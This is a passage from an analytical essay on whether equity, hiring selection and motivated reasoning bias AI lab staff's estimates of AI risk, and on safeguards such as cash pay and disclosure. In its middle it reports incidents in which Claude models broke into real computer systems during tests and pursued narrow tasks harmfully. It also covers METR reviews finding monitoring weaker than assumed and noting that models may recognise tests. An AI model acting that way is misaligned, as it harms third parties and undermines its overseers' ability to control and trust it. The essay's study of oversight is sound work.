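| Whether safety work will keep up | Models may improve faster than the company can develop safety measures | Hubinger says there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
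| Concern inside the company | Some people in the organisation are concerned | Marks says that more senior staff are generally more concerned |
| Whether companies should be building it | Success depends on having the best frontier models, which could conflict with safety | Carlsmith says a wiser and better-coordinated world would not allow any company to do so |

The two columns hardly contradict each other. The prospectus's "could" is true whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, while staff gave actual numbers. The staff's statements alone might leave a reader unsure why the company exists, whereas the prospectus lists extinction as one of many things that might go wrong, along with losing customers and paying for too much computing capacity.

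A prospectus is a poor guide to what anyone believes, though. Shareholders can sue a company for failing to mention a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk. They have much less reason to say how likely each one is, because an estimate can turn out to be wrong. Some of the mildness Mowshowitz objects to may therefore come from legal habit rather than a decision to reassure people.

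A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic has tried to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has a motive to keep the prospectus restrained, since the plan needs investors and a blunt estimate of extinction risk might scare them off. But Amodei's estimate was public before the listing, and investors still bought the shares.

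## How can bias be told apart from learning and selection?

Even if every lab employee stated their beliefs accurately in public, an outsider who saw their average risk estimate fall would not know why. Motivated reasoning, good evidence or a change of staff could each lower the average by almost the same amount.

### How a lab can become calmer when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a lab has 100 staff. Half put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and half at 10 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. Then 30 of the more worried group leave, along with 10 of the less worried, and the average among the remaining 60 falls to 16.7 per cent. The lab then hires 60 people who put the chance at 5 per cent. The average across all 120 staff is now 10.8 per cent, almost half the original figure, even though nobody changed their mind.

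Hiring lowered the average by about 6 points and departures by only 3, so the staff of a fast-growing lab can become much less worried even if few people resign. An OpenAI employee has described a similar pattern there, saying that the company had roughly doubled in size each year, many people who feared extinction from AI refused to join, and those who cared most tended to become stressed and leave. The employee also said that most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Someone replied that a company where such people feel sidelined has in effect filtered them out, so the company itself can cause the selection.

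Selection also explains some of OpenAI's 2024 departures better than learning does. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that if Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever's work on controlling superintelligence had become obsolete, both could have moved to equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable at OpenAI. This argument is stronger for Leike, who criticised the company, than for Sutskever, who said he was confident in it.

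A lab can also behave less cautiously while its staff stay just as worried. According to a 2025 forum post, an irresponsible company can consist entirely of responsible employees. A company that cares only about money would lose everything in either a bankruptcy or the end of the world, so it should regard the two as equally bad. Suppose releasing a model now brings a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, while waiting brings a 10 per cent chance of bankruptcy. Such a company would release the model, even if every employee would rather risk having to find another job than risk a catastrophe.

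An engineer who refuses to work on a release will only delay it until the company finds a replacement. Unless many refuse together, the most cautious people leave and the release goes ahead, even though nobody planned this outcome. This could happen, but the argument isn't evidence that it has happened at any particular lab. The possibility is still another reason not to infer what employees believe from what their company does.

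### One reassuring result or five misread ones

Learning and motivated reasoning both change people's minds. Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate. For example, a researcher might estimate a 20 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Of 100 possible futures that the researcher cannot yet tell apart, 20 would then be catastrophic and 80 safe. The researcher then runs a safety test that the model would pass in 80 per cent of the safe futures and 40 per cent of the catastrophic ones.

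If the model passes, 64 safe futures and 8 catastrophic ones remain possible. The researcher's estimate should then be 8 out of 72, or 11 per cent.

Only the ratio between the two pass rates matters. A 20 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The result is twice as likely if the risk is low as if it is high, so the odds fall to 1 to 8, which is again 11 per cent.

Suppose a colleague also starts at 20 per cent but sees nothing informative all year. Five events occur, such as a smooth launch or a model apologising for a mistake, that were equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, so they should not change the colleague's estimate. But the colleague wants to be reassured, and treats each event as 1.2 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. Multiplying the five factors of 1.2 gives about 2.5, so the odds of danger fall from 1:4 to about 1:10, and the estimate falls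 to 9 per cent.

A survey would record 11 per cent for the researcher who learned something and 9 per cent for the colleague who did not. Neither answer would look odd in the lab where hiring and resignations lowered the average to 10.8 per cent. The colleague would also struggle to notice the mistake, because a single misreading lowers the estimate only from 20 per cent to 17.

Bayes' rule also implies that people who reason well can't expect new evidence to reassure them on average. The model in the example had a 72 per cent chance of passing. If it had failed, 16 safe futures and 12 catastrophic ones would have remained, and the estimate would have risen to 43 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average exactly 20 per cent, which was the starting estimate. If risk-aware researchers reliably became calmer at every lab, whatever happened there, that would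 be a sign of bias. It would not be a sign of bias if researchers at one lab became calmer over a single year, because they all saw much the same news and it may really have been good.

### What would separate the explanations

Asking the same people the same question over several years would remove the effect of selection, but telling learning apart from motivated reasoning would require more information.

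| What to check | What learning predicts | What motivated reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad news of equal strength | Both move people equally far | Good news moves people further |
| Outsiders who see the same evidence | They mostly agree with staff | They are more worried than staff |
| People who leave or sell their shares | They keep their new views | They return towards their old ones |
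| Forecasts made inside the lab | They are accurate on average | They are too hopeful |

### Does bad news count as much as good news?

A researcher who puts the risk at 20 per cent and sees good news that halves the odds should lower the estimate to 11 per cent, then return to 20 after equally strong bad news. Someone who counts the good news in full but raises the odds by only a fifth after the bad news will end at 13 per cent. Repeated over several years, this bias would steadily lower a researcher's estimate even if the good and bad news were evenly balanced.

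On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a setup mistake left them connected to the internet. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that this mistake best explained such incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

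Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the disclosure, gives a less comfortable explanation. It attributes the incidents to poor security and two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

We would expect the letter from people who explain away bad news and the later explanation from people who learn from it. But both are company statements that lawyers and communications staff may have influenced, so they are poor evidence of what any researcher believed.

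In August, Anthropic also raised its official rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the old rating (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It disclosed that a gap in a safety filter related to chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and let unmonitored AI agents use sensitive resources.

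Bad news evidently does change minds at labs. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down one stage of training to improve safety, and that the summer's incidents helped persuade a number of researchers and leaders that AI development should slow down soon. This doesn't show whether equally strong good news would have changed their views more. Motivated reasoning also has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous, and break-ins at other organisations are hard to ignore.

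Bias can also affect how hard people look for bad news. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity, but that the search missed some records. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews labs' safety claims. The omitted records contained a fourth break-in, from January.

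Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no other incident as serious. People who wanted to avoid bad news would not have run the larger search. But Anthropic found the fourth incident only because outsiders were about to look at the records. The company says it had kept the original search quick so that it could disclose the incidents sooner.

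An experiment could test for this bias directly. Researchers at a lab and outsiders would read the same description of an alignment test. Half of each group, chosen at random, would be told that a model had passed the test, and the other half that it had failed. Everyone would then rate how informative the test was. If the lab researchers rated it as more informative when told the model had passed, and the outsiders did not, that would be good evidence of a bias specific to the lab.

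### Do outsiders with the same evidence agree?

METR has come closest to checking this at Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They had access to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

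They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

If Anthropic's staff had badly underestimated the current danger, METR would probably have reached a different conclusion. But METR's main reason for agreeing with them will stop applying once models become capable enough. At that point, someone who shares METR's view should become more worried, while someone who trusts the alignment training could remain calm. People who agree about the current danger may therefore disagree widely about future danger.

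The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such a difference could arise. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. On their own, these claims support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

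Suppose each claim is 2-to-1 evidence of safety. If the four are independent, they combine to 16 to 1, and a 20 per cent estimate of risk should fall to 1.5 per cent. But if all four depend on Anthropic's ability to notice when a model is hiding its aims, together they may deserve little more weight than one, which would leave the estimate near 11 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Someone who wants reassurance can report all four claims honestly and still underestimate the risk by treating them as independent.

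In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one.

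That miscount, the incomplete search, the letter to Congress and the unnoticed gap in the filter probably all made the risk look smaller than it was. If honest mistakes were equally likely to overstate or understate the risk, all four would understate it only 1 time in 16. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because reviewers look for dangers that a lab has missed, and people rarely write to newspapers to report that a lab has been too cautious.

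In November METR published two further assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR described much of the confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as open to several interpretations. METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine the evidence. It would have suggested bias if Anthropic's researchers alone had felt sure.

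Other outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the October review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. That review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report.

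The weight of METR's agreement depends on whether METR is an outsider. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges also traces some of METR's recent funding, through another organisation, to a grant-maker whose main funders invested in Anthropic, but admits there is no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

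If these ties bias METR, they probably make it kinder to Anthropic. That would make METR's agreement that the risk is low weaker evidence and its criticisms stronger evidence. Scientists without such ties would be a better comparison. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that such scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than lab staff from moving fast. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that these scientists can judge it.

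Comparing staff at rival labs is also useful. One forum commenter found it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies think their own company would use power better than whichever one replaced it. If staff at each lab think theirs is the best, they can't all be right. But people also tend to apply to companies they already admire, so selection could produce this pattern even if no job changed anyone's mind.

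### Do views return after people leave or sell?

Zarkesh came to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world mostly after he left, and the appliance company's foremen largely returned to their old opinions once they were back on the shop floor. The foremen are the better test because they lost their positions in a recession, whereas lab researchers usually choose when to leave, often because their views have already begun to change. Following researchers who left for unrelated reasons, such as a visa problem or a partner's new job, would be more informative.

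Share sales could separate the effect of money from the effect of colleagues, because someone who sells keeps the same job and friends. A study could survey Anthropic's staff about AI risk before and after they become free to sell, and compare their answers with those of OpenAI's staff, who still have no public market for their shares. The survey should include everyone who is allowed to sell, because those who do sell may already have been more worried than those who keep their shares.

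If the Anthropic staff became more worried once they could sell their shares, and the OpenAI staff did not, that would be strong evidence that the shares had biased the Anthropic staff. It would be less informative if the Anthropic staff did not become more worried. A researcher who remains calm after selling may be calm because of something they learned, or may still want to believe that joining the lab was a good decision.

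### Do forecasts made inside labs prove accurate?

Google's staff were too hopeful about their own projects, but their forecasts became more accurate as the results came in. A lab could record similar forecasts from its researchers, such as the probability that a new model will deceive its testers within three months of release.

Even a large bias can take many forecasts to detect. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 50 unrelated bad outcomes that really have a 20 per cent chance. About 10 will happen, instead of the 5 the researcher expected. If the 10 per cent forecasts were accurate, 10 or more would happen only about 1 time in 40, so this record would be fairly strong evidence that the researcher was too optimistic. With only 10 forecasts, about two outcomes would happen instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

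Labs rarely make predictions that outsiders can check this way. Cotra writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Anthropic's staff survey does contain a forecast of when AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, which people can eventually check. But an accurate forecast would show that the staff understand how powerful AI is becoming, not that they are right about how safe it is.

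Long experience with a tool does not guarantee good judgement about it. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 19 per cent slower. A lab researcher who similarly overestimated AI's capabilities might become more worried about it, so inaccurate forecasts from inside labs may overstate the risk rather than understate it.

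### Self-interested beliefs can still be true

Even proof that money had lowered a researcher's estimate of AI risk would not show that the lower estimate was wrong. Someone who sells smoke alarms has a financial reason to believe that house fires are dangerous, but the belief is still true. The researcher with five misread observations reached 9 per cent by relying on those errors, but it may still be closer to the truth than 20 per cent.

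Bias changes how much weight outsiders should give a researcher's opinion. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. An impartial expert might call AI safe 80 per cent of the time if it is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. If that expert says AI is safe, the listener should lower their estimate of the chance of danger to about 6 per cent. A lab researcher who wants AI to be safe might call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it is safe and 60 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. If that researcher says AI is safe, the listener should lower their original estimate only to about 14 per cent.

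Bias makes a researcher's reassurance weaker evidence of safety, but critics go too far if they treat the reassurance as evidence of danger. If the researcher also gives reasons, other people can judge those reasons without relying on the researcher's word. METR did this in May when it found Anthropic's argument inadequate but accepted the conclusion on other grounds.

### Incentives run in both directions

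People who warn about AI have something to gain too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) marks the first anniversary of the book of the same name, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book was an instant bestseller, and a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress. An author in that position would be embarrassed to say that the danger was much smaller than the title suggests. METR would also have less reason to exist if people stopped thinking that AI was risky.

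In a forum discussion of why AI-risk experts estimated the risk as higher than superforecasters did (people with excellent forecasting records), one commenter suggested that the experts' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Another replied that this kind of explanation is too easy to reverse, because AI developers have an equally good reason to play the risk down. A third doubted that the experts were worried about their jobs, since their skills are in demand elsewhere, but thought status might matter.

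Few critics have a financial stake close to the average Anthropic employee's equity. But the law students in the mock Supreme Court became biased with no money at stake, and a critic who has predicted disaster for twenty years has argued one side for much longer than they had. Tests of lab staff should therefore include critics. If critics become more worried after bad news about alignment but no less worried after good news, they have the same bias in the opposite direction.

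One way to check whether labs talk about danger to advertise their products is to look at what a company gives up. Amodei has defended Anthropic by listing steps that he says improved safety at a commercial cost, including support for state regulation, strict filters against biological weapons and the delay of a powerful model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

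Splitting the difference between the labs and their critics does not correct for bias, because opposite incentives can distort their estimates by different amounts. Suppose the evidence supports a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, lab staff believe 10 per cent and critics believe 60. The midpoint is 35 per cent, much further from 15 than the labs' figure. If critics instead believed 16 per cent and lab staff 1, the midpoint would be 8.5 per cent, much further from 15 than the critics' figure.

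## Which safeguards reduce the bias?

Weakening the causes of bias makes more sense than averaging the labs' estimates with their critics', because averaging does not cancel the bias out. Money is the easiest cause to change, because labs choose how to pay people and employees choose what to do with their pay. Friendship, status and pride in past work are harder to remove. Almost nobody has tested any remedy at a frontier lab, and the evidence from elsewhere is thin. In biomedical research, where people have argued about conflicts of interest for decades, Graham et al. (2025) still see a need to evaluate policies other than disclosure.

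### Should people who judge safety hold equity?

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 forum post, argues that nearly everyone at a lab whose job includes warning of danger could lose a huge sum by doing so. It proposes paying those people in cash instead of equity. A safety evaluator without equity would still have a job and friendships to protect, but a cancelled release would no longer shrink their savings.

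Replacing everyone's equity with cash would be expensive. One commenter estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 such employees would need roughly $600 million more in cash each year. Another commenter replied that only a small fraction of them evaluate risk. Replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $28 million a year on the same figures.

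The lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people might hesitate to move into or out of the role. No frontier lab seems to have tried it. An individual may struggle to arrange it alone, since Axios reports that Anthropic does not negotiate its pay offers.

The same critic made this argument to Joe Carlsmith in November 2025, just after Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. The critic wrote that someone in that job should make sure they don't stand to lose huge sums if their own evaluation suggests that further training or release is unsafe. The critic thought such people should ideally sell their other AI shares too, but that their employer's shares mattered most because staff have much more influence over their own company's value.

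Carlsmith agreed that equity creates a conflict of interest. It could bias an employee's judgement, and it could also give someone with accurate beliefs a reason to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He accepted that refusing equity would go far towards solving both problems, but noted that a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

He decided to take the equity for now anyway, partly because of how much he could donate. He also wanted security, the freedom to choose later jobs and fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He openly said that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

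Carlsmith was also unsure what general rule to promote. If safety staff gave up equity without receiving cash instead, researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more capable. He planned to keep discussing the question, and to give up the equity later if his role or the state of AI changed the trade-off.

Waiting means he will have more to lose when he reconsiders, since none of his equity had vested when he wrote this. The shares may also distort his judgement more once he thinks of them as his own. But he will know much more about how his job affects the company's decisions.

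The Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity told the critic that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily affects a researcher's views ten times as much as equity does. Someone else thought this might be true but said lab staff should still refuse equity, and should also have an explicit plan for dealing with their friends' influence. That person added that people who are pessimistic about AI need such a plan too.

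### Warnings against one's own interest

Other people in the discussion thought equity could make a warning more persuasive. An evaluator could tell colleagues that stopping a release would lower the value of everyone's shares, including the evaluator's own, but that they should stop it anyway. The person who suggested this thought it would work only inside the company. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for a lab's share price, and many already believe that labs talk about extinction to impress investors.

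A commenter on the 2024 post had similarly objected that evaluators who hold the same equity as everyone else may seem like ordinary colleagues instead of members of a rival "AI safety" tribe, so the company may be more willing to accept a costly decision from them. The critic replied that a lab has a broken system if its response to danger depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. The commenter agreed but did not expect labs to have a better one. On balance, the commenter still favoured cash over equity.

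In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) tested how people react to good advice from an adviser with a conflict of interest. Across six experiments with 1,766 participants, people trusted the adviser less after learning about the conflict, even when they could see that the advice was good. They trusted the adviser more after learning that the recommendation went against the adviser's own interest. Which effect was stronger depended on the situation.

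People lost less trust in an adviser when they learned that the conflict came from something outside the adviser's control. Sah and Feiler suggest that the loss might disappear if everyone knew that all advisers had the same conflict. A lab where nearly everyone holds equity is roughly in that situation, so the experiments give some support to the idea that shared equity helps with colleagues more than with the public.

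Equity may make an evaluator's warnings more persuasive to colleagues, but that helps only if the evaluator still gives them. Suppose a lab builds ten dangerous models. An evaluator without equity recognises eight of them, and colleagues act on 60 per cent of the warnings, which stops 4.8 models on average. If equity leads the evaluator to recognise only six, colleagues would have to act on more than 80 per cent of the warnings to stop more models. Nobody has measured at a lab how equity affects evaluators' ability to recognise dangerous models or colleagues' willingness to act on their warnings.

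### Pledging, selling and saving

A binding pledge to charity removes much of the personal gain, but not the donor's wish for a higher share price. The employee who had made such a pledge pointed out that refusing equity would not remove this motive either, because colleagues were planning to give far more money to similar causes. Even without equity, the employee would have had about 99 per cent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The employee also wondered whether the pledge had been a mistake, because it committed the money to registered charities and political donations might have done more good.

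Selling shares, like being paid in cash, leaves a researcher with less money tied to the company's share price, but the effect comes later. The researcher with 50,000 vested Anthropic shares would lose about $2.1 million if the price halved from $83. If the company's lock-up let them sell 45 per cent by early 2027, and they sold all of that, the same fall would cost them about $1.1 million. The benefit shrinks if the company keeps granting new shares. Fixing the selling schedule months ahead would also reduce the researcher's temptation to delay bad news until after a sale.

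Carlsmith plans to live so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, which addresses the fear of losing an income. A researcher with $600,000 in savings who spends $120,000 a year can look for another job for five years, while one who spends $300,000 a year can look for two. This safeguard is the easiest to adopt, and researchers can do so without anyone's permission. It does little to reduce the attraction of becoming much richer or the wish to believe that one's work has done good.

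Researchers can most easily refuse equity or leave before any of it vests, as Jacob Coxon did after four months at Anthropic. Axios notes that other AI researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years, and had presumably kept their vested stock. A new recruit could therefore treat the first six months as a trial, though few people learn enough about a lab in that time to judge it.

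### Conditions written down in advance

Mara, the hypothetical researcher, stayed at her lab after the kind of release she had said would make her resign. If she had written the promise down, she might still have stayed, but she would have found it harder to believe she had never really meant it.

Medical researchers are supposed to guard against bias by stating in advance which outcomes a clinical trial will measure, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their original plans, and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as promised. Most of the researchers didn't follow their written plans, but the plans let outsiders see that they hadn't.

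Adding a penalty helps some people. In an experiment in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account that they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers who had been offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely than others to pass a surprise test after a year.

A researcher could copy this by agreeing to give away some shares if they stayed at the lab after a particular event. The event would have to be as easy to check as nicotine in urine. "The lab releases a model after its own safety team has formally objected" would work, but "the lab becomes reckless" would rely on the same biased judgment that the promise was meant to guard against.

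The most important conditions may be impossible to state so precisely. The interviewer Rob Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, what capabilities would make him halt development. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said it would depend on other things and that he did not think he could set a threshold in advance. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of building it. If its aims were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or just get the company laughed at.

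Companies also change their written commitments. Mowshowitz describes how the third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Fortune reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge about when it would continue training. Dario Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The company may have learned that the original promise was unwise, or found it too burdensome to keep. Critics could notice the change and demand an explanation because the policy was written down, but writing it down did not prevent the change.

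### Critics, other offices and time away

Regular contact with people who disagree should counteract the filtered arguments a newcomer hears at a lab. But it takes time, confidentiality limits what a researcher can discuss, and the evidence that it corrects a bias is mixed. For example, listing the weaknesses of their own case helped business students but not practising lawyers. Friends who disagree may be more useful if they can also ask why the researcher's estimate has changed since last year.

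A lab could also move its safety evaluators further from the people whose work they judge. The betting patterns at Google suggest that a separate floor might be enough. But the evaluators would then miss useful informal comments, such as an engineer's remark at lunch that a test looked easy to cheat.

Fixed terms are a stronger safeguard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants to seven years at one site, so that they keep some distance from the staff. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. The case of the foremen who went back to the shop floor suggests that leaving a role can undo some of its effects. But a lab with four-year terms would lose people just as they had learned to recognise subtle faults in its models.

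### Anthropic's question about a worthless stock

Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero is meant to prevent bias by selecting people who care less about money. According to Axios, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, but some applicants remembered only a general question about giving up revenue for safety. A former employee said the company suggests questions but does not fully script the interviews, which could explain why applicants remember different questions.

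Two former employees told Axios that the question had not always been part of the hiring process, although posts on an anonymous forum suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. That fits Amodei's reported worry that newer employees may be joining for the wrong reasons.

Candidates can easily rehearse an answer to Anthropic's interview question about money and mission, and some now pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. The question only affects who is hired, so it could make the average recruit less interested in money without protecting anyone from later drift. Anthropic could test whether the answers predict behavior by comparing them with what recruits did years later when a safety decision threatened the share price.

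### Rules for officials, auditors and drug reviewers

Other professions rely less on good intentions. A US federal official generally may not work on a matter that would affect their own finances. They can recuse themselves, leaving the decision to someone else, or sell the investment. An exemption usually covers holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company. The researcher with $4.15 million of Anthropic shares has more than 270 times that. Officials who have to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, which makes the rule easier to follow.

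Drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration generally may not own shares in the companies they regulate. Accountants who work on an audit, and their immediate families, may not own shares in the client. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes how regulators separated auditing from consulting after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also sold it lucrative consulting.

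Recusal would be hard to copy at a lab, because nearly everyone who understands the model owns equity. Selling the shares or bringing in outsiders would be more practical. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people without a conflict of interest should at minimum take part in high-stakes decisions. He also doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, a problem that rules about shares would not fix.

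Financial ties may influence experts who advise on drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined about 15 years of votes by members of the FDA's advisory committees. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for members without ties. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such tendency. Members with ties only to the company may have had different opinions before they took the money, so the comparison doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote.

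If the same pattern holds for AI, a safety evaluator who exchanged Anthropic shares for shares in every large AI company would have less reason to favour an Anthropic release, because cancelling it might help rivals whose shares the evaluator also owned. The exchange would not remove the bias against slowing the whole industry, since a slowdown could reduce the value of all the shares.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested outside inspection more directly. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and sometimes had other inspectors check their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment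 changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the pay mattered by itself. The auditors probably also knew that many of their old readings were false, whereas a biased AI researcher believes what they report.

Labs have begun to give outside evaluators access. METR's reviews found faults that Anthropic's staff had missed, but METR depended on the company for that access. An outside evaluator who worked inside a lab every day would see more evidence but also make friends there, so a fixed term and a separate source of pay would be useful for that person too.

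### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

Disclosure is an easier remedy because lab researchers can keep their shares as long as they tell the audience about them. However, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse.

The experiment, described in Cain's dissertation, used 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The experimenters told estimators about this conflict of interest in only half of the cases where it existed. Every adviser also gave a private estimate and could earn a bonus if it was accurate.

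| Average over the six jars, which really held $18.16 | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when their conflict of interest was hidden, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess happened to be almost exactly right because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, but individual guesses were further from the truth.

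*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers more biased. Some advisers exaggerated more because they expected the listener to discount what they said. People also thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had been warned. In a version of the experiment with real house prices, the people receiving advice again did worse after disclosure. A later replication also found that disclosure increased advisers' bias.

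For lab researchers, the private estimates may be the most important numbers in the table. Advisers with a conflict privately valued the jars slightly higher than advisers without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and disclosing the conflict hardly changed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people say than about what they believe. A researcher who has disclosed their shares to an audience might feel freer to give an optimistic talk but remain just as worried in private.

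Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose between pay that rewarded honest advice and potentially higher pay that rewarded misleading advice. The share who took the second option was 63 per cent when nobody would find out and 33 per cent when they had to disclose their choice. In another experiment, with 248 university alumni, the shares were 39 and 16 per cent. A lab could apply this by offering safety evaluators a choice of cash or equity of equal value and publishing what each person chose.

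*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) found that most advisers chose to have a conflict of interest when they could have avoided one. Advisers who cared about their reputations gave fairly honest advice until disclosure of conflicts was introduced, and then became biased. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias where people think a good adviser puts clients first, and increase it where they expect advisers to look after themselves. AI safety evaluation is too new to have a settled norm of either kind.

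Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that several of the studies favourable to disclosure made lying unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers in those studies knew that their advice was false, and disclosure discouraged them from giving it. Someone who sincerely believes a convenient estimate isn't lying, so disclosure may be least effective against the kind of bias that critics of the labs worry about most.

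### A survey that could measure drift

A university could find out much more by surveying the same people before they apply to a lab, every year they work there, and after they leave. The first survey should come that early because even the prospect of a job gives someone a stake. Doctoral programmes and AI safety fellowships would be good places to recruit participants. If 1,000 people took part and 300 joined labs, the other 700 would form a comparison group that had seen the same public news.

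The survey should ask separately for:

- the probability of a clearly defined catastrophe by a fixed date
- when powerful AI will arrive, and how dangerous it would be if it did
- whether the person's own lab makes the world safer
- what would make the person resign
- whether they would state all these views in public
- how much equity they have, in broad bands, including how much has vested, how much they have sold and how much they have pledged

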